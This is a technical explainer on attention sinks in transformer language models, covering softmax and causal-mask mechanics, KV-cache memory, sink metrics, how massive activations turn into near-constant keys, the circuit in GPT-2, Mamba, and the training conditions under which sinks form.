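# Attention sinks and streaming windows in language models, and the bias toward earlier context

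## How causal attention and the key-value cache work

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all such models rely on attention, an operation that computes, for each piece of text, a weighted mixture of information from the pieces up to that point. The first few pieces regularly receive a large share of the weight, whatever their content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these pieces attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They matter because engineers often want to save memory by discarding part of a long text, and some models fail when the beginning is removed. A separate finding, easily confused with attention sinks, is that a model's answers depend on where in the text the evidence appears.

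The network design behind both findings is the transformer, which comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*.

### Tokens, layers and residual connections

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The original design had six layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given depth is called its hidden state.

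Each part computes an update and adds it to the incoming hidden state instead of overwriting it. The path that carries the old vector around the computation is called a residual connection. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a running sum called the residual stream. A token's hidden state equals its original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Information in the sum persists unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Because updates are added, an attention layer can leave a token as it was only by adding a vector close to zero, and the standard attention formula makes that harder than one might expect.

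### Queries, keys, values and the softmax

Attention runs in several parallel copies per layer, the heads (eight in the original transformer). Each head multiplies the hidden state of every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* determine how well the two match for this head. The value of token *j* is what the head copies over to token *i* if they do. The score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length *d*:

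$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The division keeps the scores moderate. If the components of both vectors are independent with variance one, their dot product has variance *d*. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push the next step into a range where training gets almost no signal.

That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}$$

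The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens *l* visible to token *i*. The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and another learned matrix maps the total back into the residual stream. Because the denominator is the total of the exponentials, the weights a head computes for token *i* sum to one. Exponentials of finite scores are positive, so every visible token gets some weight, though it may be very small.

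Consider a head with four visible tokens:

| Case | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| One good match | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017 |
| No match, all equally poor | −5, −5, −5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| No match, slight differences | −4, −5, −5, −6 | 0.534, 0.197, 0.197, 0.072 |

The top row shows the case attention seems designed for: one token matches well, and the head copies mostly from it. In the middle row, every exponential is tiny, about 0.007, but the softmax divides each by the sum of all four equal values, so each token still receives a quarter of the weight. In the bottom row, a token that matches badly receives more than half of the weight because the other three match as badly or worse. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so lowering all four scores by the same amount cannot show that no token matches.

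Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, calls this a bug in the formula. As all *k* scores fall toward minus infinity, the weights tend to 1/*k*, but Miller wants them to tend to zero. The head therefore still adds an average of value vectors to a token for which it has no information. It can come close to adding nothing if it puts its weight on a token whose value vector is small. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, ascribe roughly this role to the attention sink.

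### The causal mask

During training, the whole text is present and the model predicts every token in a single pass, so it could copy each answer from the next position. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes the weights of those tokens exactly zero, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. During generation, the problem does not arise because the later tokens do not exist yet.

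Causal attention makes the positions unequal. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is one in every head of every layer, whatever the scores. As Gu and colleagues point out, its hidden state therefore depends only on its own initial vector. Every token in the text can attend to the first token, while the last token is visible only to itself.

Under causal attention, earlier tokens can receive more total attention simply because more tokens can see them. Suppose that each of four tokens spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. The first token puts a weight of 1 on itself, the second puts 1/2 on each of two tokens, the third 1/3 on each of three, and the fourth 1/4 on each of four. The first token then receives 2.08 units of attention in total, the second 1.08, the third 0.58 and the fourth 0.25, even though no token weights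 earlier tokens more heavily than later ones it can see. A fair measure of bias toward early tokens therefore has to compare the weight on a token with its even share, the weight it would get if attention were spread equally over the visible tokens.

### Position encodings

The score formula does not include token order. If the earlier tokens changed places but kept their hidden states, a head would compute the same output for the current token. Vaswani and colleagues encoded position by adding sine and cosine values to the token vectors before the first layer. Many later models alter the attention scores instead.

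*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed rotary encoding, which is the most common choice according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the dot product of a query and a key only through the difference between their positions. The pairs rotate at different speeds. With the usual settings, the fastest turns one radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest takes tens of thousands of tokens.

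Su and colleagues presented the decay of dependency between tokens with distance as an advantage of rotary encoding. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) dispute that this decay is general. It appears when all queries and keys are the same constant vector, but when they are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that makes the attention weight peak at exactly that distance. Rotary encoding therefore allows a preference for nearby text but does not force one. In Google's Gemma 7B, they found heads that use the fast rotations to attend to specific distances, for instance to the previous token.

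In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) describe ALiBi ("attention with linear biases"), which subtracts from each attention score a penalty equal to the distance between the two tokens times a fixed slope. The slope differs by head, ranging from 1/2 to 1/256 in a model with eight heads. In the steepest head, a token ten positions back loses 5 points of score, which divides its exponential by about 150. In the flattest head, it loses 0.04 points, which barely changes its weight. ALiBi doesn't change the value vectors, so position affects how much a head copies from a token but not the content it copies.

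### The KV cache

A model generates text one token at a time, and at each step the newest token attends to all earlier tokens, using its query and their keys and values. The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing an earlier token's hidden state, so its keys and values never change. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. Queries are not cached because each is used only at its own step.

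*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it reads the entire cache to produce each new token, then appends that token's keys and values in every layer.

For a standard transformer the memory that one token occupies is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

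where the factor 2 stands for key and value. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works this out for Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and stores each number in 2 bytes. The result is 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB, on top of 140 GB for the model itself, and a million tokens take 328 GB. One Nvidia H100, a common data-center processor, has 80 GB of memory.

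Designers have found several ways to reduce the memory the cache needs per token. The table combines Singh's figures with those from *Minima-KV* (2026) for the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B.

| Model | Layers with a KV cache | Stored per layer | Memory per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 40 key-value heads | 0.82 MB |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 8 key-value heads | 0.33 MB |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 8 key-value heads | 0.52 MB |
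| DeepSeek-V2 | 60 | one compressed vector | 0.07 MB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 64 | 4 key-value heads | 0.07 MB |

Llama-3-70B needs less cache memory per token than the much smaller Llama-2-13B because each of its key-value heads serves eight query heads. Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in only one layer out of four, and the other layers keep a fixed-size state. In all five models, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. A larger cache also slows decoding, which rereads the whole cache for every token. Li and colleagues estimate that a model like Llama-3-70B reads about 1.5 petabytes of keys and values while generating 32K tokens from a 128K-token prompt.

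Eviction saves memory by removing a token's keys and values from the cache, so no later token can attend to it. Any information that other tokens have already copied from the evicted token remains in their own keys and values, but the model can no longer retrieve the original, even if a later question depends on its exact content.

### Perplexity

To find out whether a change of this kind harms a model, researchers usually begin with perplexity. They run the model over a real text of *T* tokens, record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and compute

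$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In one comparison by Press and colleagues on Wikipedia text, a model with the older wave encoding reached 18.67 and one with ALiBi reached 17.60, a solid gain for that test.

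Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it can hide the loss of distant context. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a fact from far back, and eviction cuts the model's probability for that token from 0.9 to 0.001. The model has in effect lost the fact, but its perplexity rises by only 0.7 percent, say from 10 to 10.07.

### Three senses of "bias toward earlier context"

The phrase can refer to attention weight: heads give early tokens more than their even share. One reads this directly off the softmax.

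Bias toward earlier context can also refer to influence, which is how much the model's output changes when an early token is altered. Researchers estimate influence with gradients or by blanking out the token. Attention weight is a poor measure of influence, partly because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector that may be small, and partly because information travels in several hops, from an early token to a middle one in one layer and onward in the next. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyzes the second effect mathematically. In this analysis, the causal mask increases the influence of early tokens from layer to layer and works against any decay with distance caused by the position encoding.

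The remaining sense concerns accuracy, which is measured by moving the evidence for a question to different places in the input and counting correct answers. The best-known pattern is "lost in the middle", in which accuracy is lower for evidence in the middle than at either end. Strong influence does not imply high accuracy, since an opening sentence can affect the style of an answer without making that sentence's facts easier to retrieve. Attention weight on the first token can also be high when accuracy on early evidence is not, because much of that weight comes from heads with no relevant token to attend to, and the first token's small value vector adds almost nothing to the answer.

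## What an attention sink is and how it works inside the model

An attention sink is a token that receives an exceptionally large share of attention even though its content contributes little to the task. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this mismatch as the essential property in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. If a text repeats an unusual surname, for example, an attention head that attends to earlier mentions may put nearly all its weight on one token, but that token is not a sink because it carries the information the head needs.

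Researchers noticed this pattern years before it was called an attention sink. Google's BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions, places a marker at the start of its input and a separator between segments. According to the survey, BERT's early heads attend mostly to the start marker, its middle heads to the separator and its deep heads to periods and commas. These tokens often take more than half of a head's attention. Researchers called this a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. When a head has nothing to add, it puts its attention on a separator and leaves the token it is processing almost unchanged. In 2019 Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov described the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-2, where the attention goes to the first token, and called it "null attention".

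BERT has attention sinks but no causal mask, so the mask cannot be the only cause of sinks. The mask probably explains why sinks form at the start of the text in models that generate from left to right, since the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to.

### Measuring a sink

Sink mass is the average weight that later tokens give to the first token. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, define it for a text of *T* tokens and a model with *L* softmax layers of *H* heads each as

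$$\sigma = \frac{1}{L\,H\,(T-1)} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=2}^{T} a^{(\ell,h)}_{t,1}$$

The sum starts at the second token because the first always gives itself a weight of one. A single average doesn't show how the heads differ. A sink mass of 0.4 could mean that every head puts 40 percent of its weight on the first token, or that 40 percent of the heads put all of their weight there and the others put none. Rizwan and colleagues therefore also report the highest sink mass in any layer. In their baseline model it was 63 percent, while the average was 32 percent.

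The sink rate counts heads instead. Gu and colleagues first compute each head's average weight on the first token, this time including the first token's weight on itself, and then take the share of heads above a threshold:

$$\alpha^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a^{(\ell,h)}_{t,1} \qquad\qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{L\,H}\sum_{\ell,h} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\alpha^{(\ell,h)} > 0.3\right]$$

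They concede that they have no principled reason for choosing exactly 0.3. They chose it because it is strict and because the result changes little with text length, though they still recommend comparing models at one fixed length, such as 64 tokens. The rate counts a head at 0.31 the same as one at 0.95. It is also unreliable for very short texts. In a text of nine tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly averages 0.314 on the first token and so counts as a sink head.

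Both measures, as researchers usually report them, look only at the first token. A third test, which the survey gives, can find sinks anywhere. It adds up all the attention that token *j* receives and compares the total with the average total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{ij} \;>\; \tau \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{ik}$$

Every token gives out attention weights that sum to one, so the average on the right is always one, and a token counts as a sink if it collects more than τ units. The survey mentions a τ of 1,000. With that value, a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink, and neither can the last 999 positions of a longer text, because too few tokens can attend to them. A low τ can label a token a sink even when attention is spread evenly. In a text of 100 tokens with even attention, the first token collects 5.2 units, which exceeds a τ of 5.

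All of these formulas measure only how much attention a token receives. To check whether the token also contributes little to the output, one has to look at its value vector or blank out its content and see whether the output changes.

### Why the even share matters

A token's share of attention shrinks as the text grows, even if its weight relative to each other token stays the same, because the shares must sum to one across more tokens. A falling share therefore doesn't show that a sink is weakening. Rizwan and colleagues trained eight-layer models of about a million parameters on texts of 96 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 768. In the ordinary softmax model, the first token's share fell from 0.316 at 96 tokens to 0.126 at 768. Relative to an even share of 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, it rose from about 30 times to 97 times.

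That correction goes in the right direction but overshoots. Only the last token sees all *T* tokens, and the tokens before it divide their attention among fewer. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, use the exact baseline, which averages 1/*t* over the tokens whose attention goes into the measurement. For sink mass as defined above, it is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{1}{t}$$

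This baseline is 0.044 at 96 tokens and 0.008 at 768. Measured against it, the first token in Rizwan's model received about 7 times its even share of attention in the short texts and about 16 times in the long ones. The sink still grows relative to even attention, but it roughly doubles rather than triples, and it starts from a much lower level. The exact values are unreliable, since three training runs that differed only in their random seed gave sink masses of 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405.

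The raw share is still useful for measuring how much attention is left for the rest of the text. If a head gives the first token half of its weight, the remaining tokens split the other half, whether there are a hundred of them or a million.

### Sinks in open-weight models

Gu and colleagues measured sink rates on ordinary text, on random sequences of tokens and on a single token repeated throughout:

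| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most heads still have a sink when the input is random tokens, which is good evidence that the sink does not depend on what the text means. (The zeros for a repeated token are explained below.) Sinks appear even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. Training a model to follow instructions barely changes the sink rate in the Llama models and lowers it from 97 to 88 percent in Mistral-7B.

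Yang and Song recorded the layer at which the sink forms in newer models. They defined this as the first layer in which at least half of the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3, counting only attention from the 17th token onward. They ran 20 to 50 prompts per model, mostly 64 tokens long. Layer numbers in the table start at one.

| Model | Where the sink forms |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | often around the fifth layer |
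| Qwen3-8B | fourth layer in 10 prompts, eighth in 40 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | varies a good deal with the prompt |
| Gemma 3-12B | early, then strengthens |
| Llama 3.1-8B | present in the first layer measured |
| GPT-OSS-20B | depends on the layer's type of attention |
| Qwen3.6-27B | appears, disappears and reappears |

The last two models mix different kinds of layers. Some layers of GPT-OSS-20B attend only to a window of recent tokens, so the weight on the first token is zero once that token has left the window. For Qwen3.6-27B, Yang and Song looked only at the full-attention layers. On texts of 256 tokens, 11 of 50 prompts met the criterion in the 16th layer, none in the 20th, 11 in the 48th and none in the 52nd. Across all layers, 27 of the 50 prompts met it at least once, compared with 45 of 50 on texts of 64 tokens. Saying that a model has a sink is therefore less precise for such hybrids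 than for Llama.

Sinks still appear in new designs, though. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model whose heads read only selected parts of the context. Many of these heads still give the first token considerable weight, even when the selection isn't required to include it. Rizwan and colleagues quote a sink mass of 46.7 percent for a conventional model with 15 billion parameters.

### How the first token acquires a massive activation

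In most current models, the mechanism starts with massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates of the first token's hidden state that can exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced their origin in the Llama and Qwen families in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026).

The first token attends only to itself, so the attention part of each layer multiplies that token's normalized vector by a matrix that doesn't depend on the text. For any other token, the attention output depends on the tokens before it. In the early layers, these fixed multiplications push the first token's hidden state toward the same direction, whatever word it represents.

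A feed-forward part then amplifies whatever points in that direction. In these models, the feed-forward part computes two projections of the hidden state and multiplies them together. For a few coordinates in one or two early layers, the two projections are nearly parallel, so their product behaves like a square:

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k \,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state, *s* is the direction in question and λ<sub>k</sub> is a large constant for coordinate *k*. Squaring makes the amplifier very selective. A normalized hidden state with 4,096 coordinates has length 64, so the squared term is about 3,300 when its cosine with *s* is 0.9 and about 10 when the cosine is 0.05. The affected coordinates share nearly the same *s*, which explains why they jump together and keep almost fixed ratios to each other.

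Sun and colleagues tested each token in the vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65 percent of the 32,000 tokens acquired a massive activation there, and the figure was above 98 percent in all seven models they tested. Most of the exceptions were characters from rare scripts, whose vectors had barely changed during training. Tokens rarely acquired a massive activation at later positions.

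The large values persist in the residual stream because the middle layers add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the stack, one or a few layers write values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the large values before the model makes its prediction. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the large values appear in the feed-forward part of the second layer and disappear in the feed-forward part of the 31st. The survey reproduces attention maps of the same model that fit this timing. Heads in the first two layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and from the third layer on they concentrate on the first token.

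Some models split the feed-forward part into many separate networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In these models, the sink can depend on a very small number of experts. The survey reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B caused a catastrophic loss of performance. Sink tokens are sent to these experts with unusually high routing scores, and removing the experts also makes the sink collapse.

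### From a massive activation to a nearly constant key

The huge values don't reach the attention heads directly. Before each attention part, the model normalizes the hidden state *h*, usually with a step called RMSNorm:

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here *d* is the number of coordinates in the hidden state. The output always has length √*d*, so no coordinate can exceed that value. If a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, with two at 2,000 and 1,000 and the rest around 1, its length is about 2,237, so normalization multiplies everything by 0.0286. The two large coordinates become 57 and 29, and the others shrink to about 0.03. In a token without outliers, coordinates around 1 would stay around 1.

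The ordinary coordinates held nearly all the information that distinguished this token from others. After normalization, two different first tokens with the same pair of outliers have a cosine similarity above 0.999. Sun and colleagues measured similarities close to 1 in Llama 2 7B for tokens whose hidden states differed considerably before the amplifying layer.

The model computes the key by multiplying this vector by a fixed matrix. The key is essentially a weighted sum of the few rows of the key matrix that belong to the outlier coordinates, so it hardly changes from one text to another. Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually span only one or two dimensions of a head's key space, which has 128 dimensions in Llama 2 7B. Through training, a head can learn queries that lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so that nearly every query gives the first token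 a high score. In other heads, the queries lie closer to ordinary keys, and attention follows the content of the text. The massive activation therefore makes a sink possible, but each head's weights determine whether it has one.

Although the first token's hidden state is large, Gu and colleagues found that its key in LLaMA3-8B is much shorter than the average key. The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The first token gets a high score because its high cosine outweighs its key's short length. For example, a key 40 percent as long as the others gets a higher score if its cosine with the query is 0.8 and theirs is 0.2.

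An attention head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others. When Sun and colleagues trained models from scratch with different head sizes, the sink rate rose from 4 percent with 8 dimensions per head to 46 percent with 128.

### Why attending to the sink adds almost nothing

The first token's value vector is computed from the same nearly constant input as its key, but with a different matrix. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that this value vector is much shorter than average. Since a few large coordinates make up almost all of the input, a short value vector means the value matrix has small entries for those coordinates, or entries whose contributions cancel. In effect, the model has learned weights that make these coordinates contribute strongly to the key but weakly to the value.

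If a head gives 0.8 of its attention weight to the sink, whose value vector has length 0.1, and divides the remaining 0.2 among tokens whose value vectors have length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.28. Without the sink, the head could write a vector of length 1 into the residual stream. By changing the weight on the sink, the head can therefore reduce how much the other tokens contribute to its output at one position and increase it at the next. The output doesn't reach exactly zero, but the sink's own contribution is small and nearly the same each time.

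An attention sink is the clearest case of a token that receives high attention although its content has little influence. Changing which word comes first would barely alter the sink's key and value. But removing the token would make each remaining weight in the example grow fivefold, because the weights must still sum to one.

### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 reaches the same result by a different route. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest version, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Two features set it apart from Llama. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token vectors at the start, and it adds a learned constant, or bias, to each query and key. With query bias *b*<sub>Q</sub>, the score before division by √*d* is

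$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_q x_i)\cdot(W_k x_j) \;+\; b_Q \cdot (W_k x_j) \;+\; \text{terms that do not depend on } j$$

The terms that do not depend on *j* are the same for all visible tokens and cancel in the softmax. The middle term does not depend on the query, so it raises or lowers the score of token *j* by the same amount for every query. This term is far larger for the first token than for any other.

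Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the attention sink to the first position vector. The first layer's feed-forward part turns this vector into massive activations at three coordinates, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The query bias, passed through the key matrix, is also largest at these coordinates. Multiplying the two patterns gives the first token a high attention score whatever the query.

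To test this, they changed one component at a time and measured the average share of attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens, drawn from movie reviews, math problems and code, and averaged over the layers where sinks are strong. If each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, this share would be 0.034.

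| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Swap their raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward parts | 0.283 |
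| Zero the key weights at the three outlier coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights at three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Erasing the first token's position information removes the sink almost entirely, while erasing the word itself has no effect. Later layers respond to the position signal only after the first feed-forward layer has transformed it, so swapping the raw position vectors at that stage changes nothing. Without the query bias, the first token still gets 0.251 of the attention, more than seven times its even share, so something else in the model also contributes to the sink.

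None of the components is necessary for sinks in general. Many models have no query bias, others have no position vectors, and sinks occur even in transformers without feed-forward parts. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training forms a sink using whatever components the architecture has. If so, a repair that disables one component may work in one model and fail in another, or training may form the sink another way.

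### Can massive activations and sinks be separated?

In the standard design, the two nearly always occur together, on the same tokens. Sun and colleagues tested whether they must. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time:

| Design | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
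| Extra normalization after each part of a layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalizing the input only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A squashing function on each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

The three changes to normalization remove most of the massive activation but leave the sink in place. The clearest case is the squashing function, which treats each coordinate separately, so a few large values can't shrink all the others and thereby produce a constant key. The model that uses it still has a higher sink rate than the standard model. These models still distinguish the first token from the rest, but Sun and colleagues did not trace how.

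The bottom row shows the reverse. The model never had to predict tokens early in a text, and most of its sinks are gone, but its activations are eleven times larger than normal. Sinks and large activations can therefore each exist largely without the other. Perplexity hardly differs between the models. This evidence is strong because it comes from training whole models rather than from correlations in finished ones, but it covers only one model size and a fairly short training run.

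Evidence from a fully trained model supports the same conclusion. In Qwen3-8B, Yang and Song saw the extreme activation appear in the seventh layer for all 50 prompts, the same layer where Sun and colleagues located the amplifying feed-forward part. For 40 prompts, the sink formed one layer later, as the mechanism predicts. For the other 10, it formed in the fourth layer, three layers before the activation, so the activation could not have caused it. Rizwan and colleagues also found that the sink and the activation varied independently in their tiny models, but their results differed so much between training runs that they add little evidence.

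Massive activations are probably the usual way that models with standard normalization form a sink. They give attention heads a key they can reliably attend to, and models trained without them learn to form a sink another way.

### Sinks on other tokens

The first token is the most common sink, but the survey also lists strong delimiters, such as periods and newlines, and words with little meaning of their own. Sun and colleagues explain the delimiters by the same amplifier. In the early layers, normalization gives these tokens unusually large vectors, which causes each one to attend mainly to itself in many heads. This is nearly what happens to the first token, which can attend only to itself. The fixed multiplications then carry the delimiter toward the same direction *s*, and it acquires the same outliers and almost the same key.

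This also explains the zeros for repeated tokens in the sink-rate table. In Mistral and Llama, position affects queries and keys but not values. When a text repeats a single token, every position therefore averages over identical values and gets the same result as the first, however it distributes its attention weights. Gu and colleagues prove that all the hidden states are then identical. Every token has the massive activation, so attention spreads over all of them and no head gives the first token enough attention to exceed the threshold. GPT2-XL keeps a sink rate of 62 percent on the same input because its position vectors make the first token different from the rest.

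Sinks also occur in image models, which divide a picture into patches and treat them as tokens. The survey finds sinks on uniform background patches near the edges. These patches receive high attention and have small value vectors, like the first token in a language model.

### First-token concentration in Mamba

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without softmax attention. Instead of storing a key and a value for every past token, Mamba keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at each step. The result suggests that sinks don't come only from the softmax, but the paper's definition of attention needs to be interpreted with care.

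Unrolling Mamba's updates shows that the output for token *l* is a sum over the tokens up to *l*, each multiplied by a coefficient. For an earlier token *j*, the coefficient in one channel, meaning one coordinate of the hidden state, is

$$A_{lj} = (x_l^{\top} S\, x_j)\;\Delta(x_j)\;\exp\!\Big(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{l}\Delta(x_k)\Big)$$

The learned matrix *S* plays roughly the role of matching queries with keys. The step size Δ is positive and depends on the token, and *a* is a positive decay constant. Nguyen and colleagues use these coefficients as "hidden attention". Unlike softmax weights, they can be negative and need not sum to one.

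The team adapted the sink rate by counting channels instead of heads, and kept the threshold of 0.3. They sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels per layer in Falcon-Mamba-7B and tested them on 170 texts of 16 tokens each. The share of channels above the threshold for the first token rises with depth, and in the last layers the first token dominates all other positions.

They also offer a mathematical explanation. For a simplified, continuous version of Mamba in which all channels share the same step size and decay, they prove that under certain conditions the later tokens' hidden states converge exponentially to the first token's direction or its opposite, from almost any starting point. This result describes how similar the hidden states become, not how much weight the first token receives.

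The measurement is suggestive but still weak evidence. The threshold of 0.3 was meant for shares of a fixed total, which these coefficients don't have. Even if they did, attention spread evenly over 16 tokens would already give the first token an average of 0.21. The exponential factor also shrinks the coefficient with every further token, so a concentration visible after 16 tokens may be gone after 1,000. Earlier work on Mamba by Endy and colleagues, which Ran-Milo and colleagues cite, found little or no sink. Measurements on longer texts, with coefficients scaled to a common total, would show whether Mamba has anything comparable to the sink in softmax models.

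## Why training produces attention sinks

A language model has no attention sink at the start of training; one forms as the model learns. Researchers can learn much about which conditions make it form by changing one condition and training again. It is harder to find out what the trained model uses the sink for, because a model that fails when its sink is removed may only have come to rely on it, and another model could have learned to work without one.

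### Small models trained under different conditions

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, each with about 60 million parameters (excluding word vectors), 10 layers and 8 heads per layer. The standard run used 5 billion tokens in chunks of 2,048. It produced a sink rate of 18 percent, far below the 92 to 99 percent they found in full-sized Llama models, so the experiments are better evidence of what starts a sink than of what makes it dominate.

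In Gu and colleagues' standard training run, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then grew. A lower learning rate, meaning smaller updates at each step, delayed the sink and left it weaker even after extra steps. Changing the batch size had no effect. Cutting the amount of text while keeping the number of steps the same made the sink disappear. The models trained on little text also overfitted, but further runs indicated that overfitting was not why the sink disappeared.

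Weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's weights toward zero, has a less regular effect. The sink rate was 15 percent without it, 18 percent at the standard setting of 0.1 and 41 percent at 0.5. At 2.0 it fell to 6 percent, but at that setting the model also predicted text much worse.

In other runs, Gu and colleagues changed the first tokens of each training chunk. Replacing the first token with a random one raised the sink rate to 27 percent, although the model could learn nothing from that token's meaning. When they made the first two tokens random, the sink moved to the second, and when they put the same token second or third in every chunk, the sink moved to that token. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which a fixed token near the start took over the sink, but one about 16 tokens in did not, and the sink stayed on the first token. This may be because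 a sink that far in would be useless to all the tokens before it.

Which tokens the model has to predict also affects where the sink forms. A model normally doesn't have to predict the first token of a chunk. When Gu and colleagues extended this exemption to the first five tokens, the sink formed on one of those five, though not necessarily the first.

### Rotary encoding and the isolated first token

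Attention sinks form without rotary encoding, and even without any position encoding, even though the sink tends to form at one position. In models that Gu and colleagues trained, the sink rate was 18 percent with rotary encoding, 21 percent with ALiBi and 20 percent with no position encoding. Three older methods gave rates of 33 to 36 percent.

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models with rotary encoding depend on it for their sinks. They rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position. In a separate test, they left the encoding unchanged and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the first token always does. They left out the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models place before the text. The table gives the sink rate at each position.

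| Model | First token, unchanged | First token, key rotated | 16th token, unchanged | 16th token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Changing the position encoding hardly affects the sink, but isolating a token creates one. Kiya and colleagues changed only the first token's key and left the queries alone, so their result doesn't rule out every contribution from rotary encoding. But together with Gu's model, which has no position encoding, it makes rotary encoding very unlikely to be the cause.

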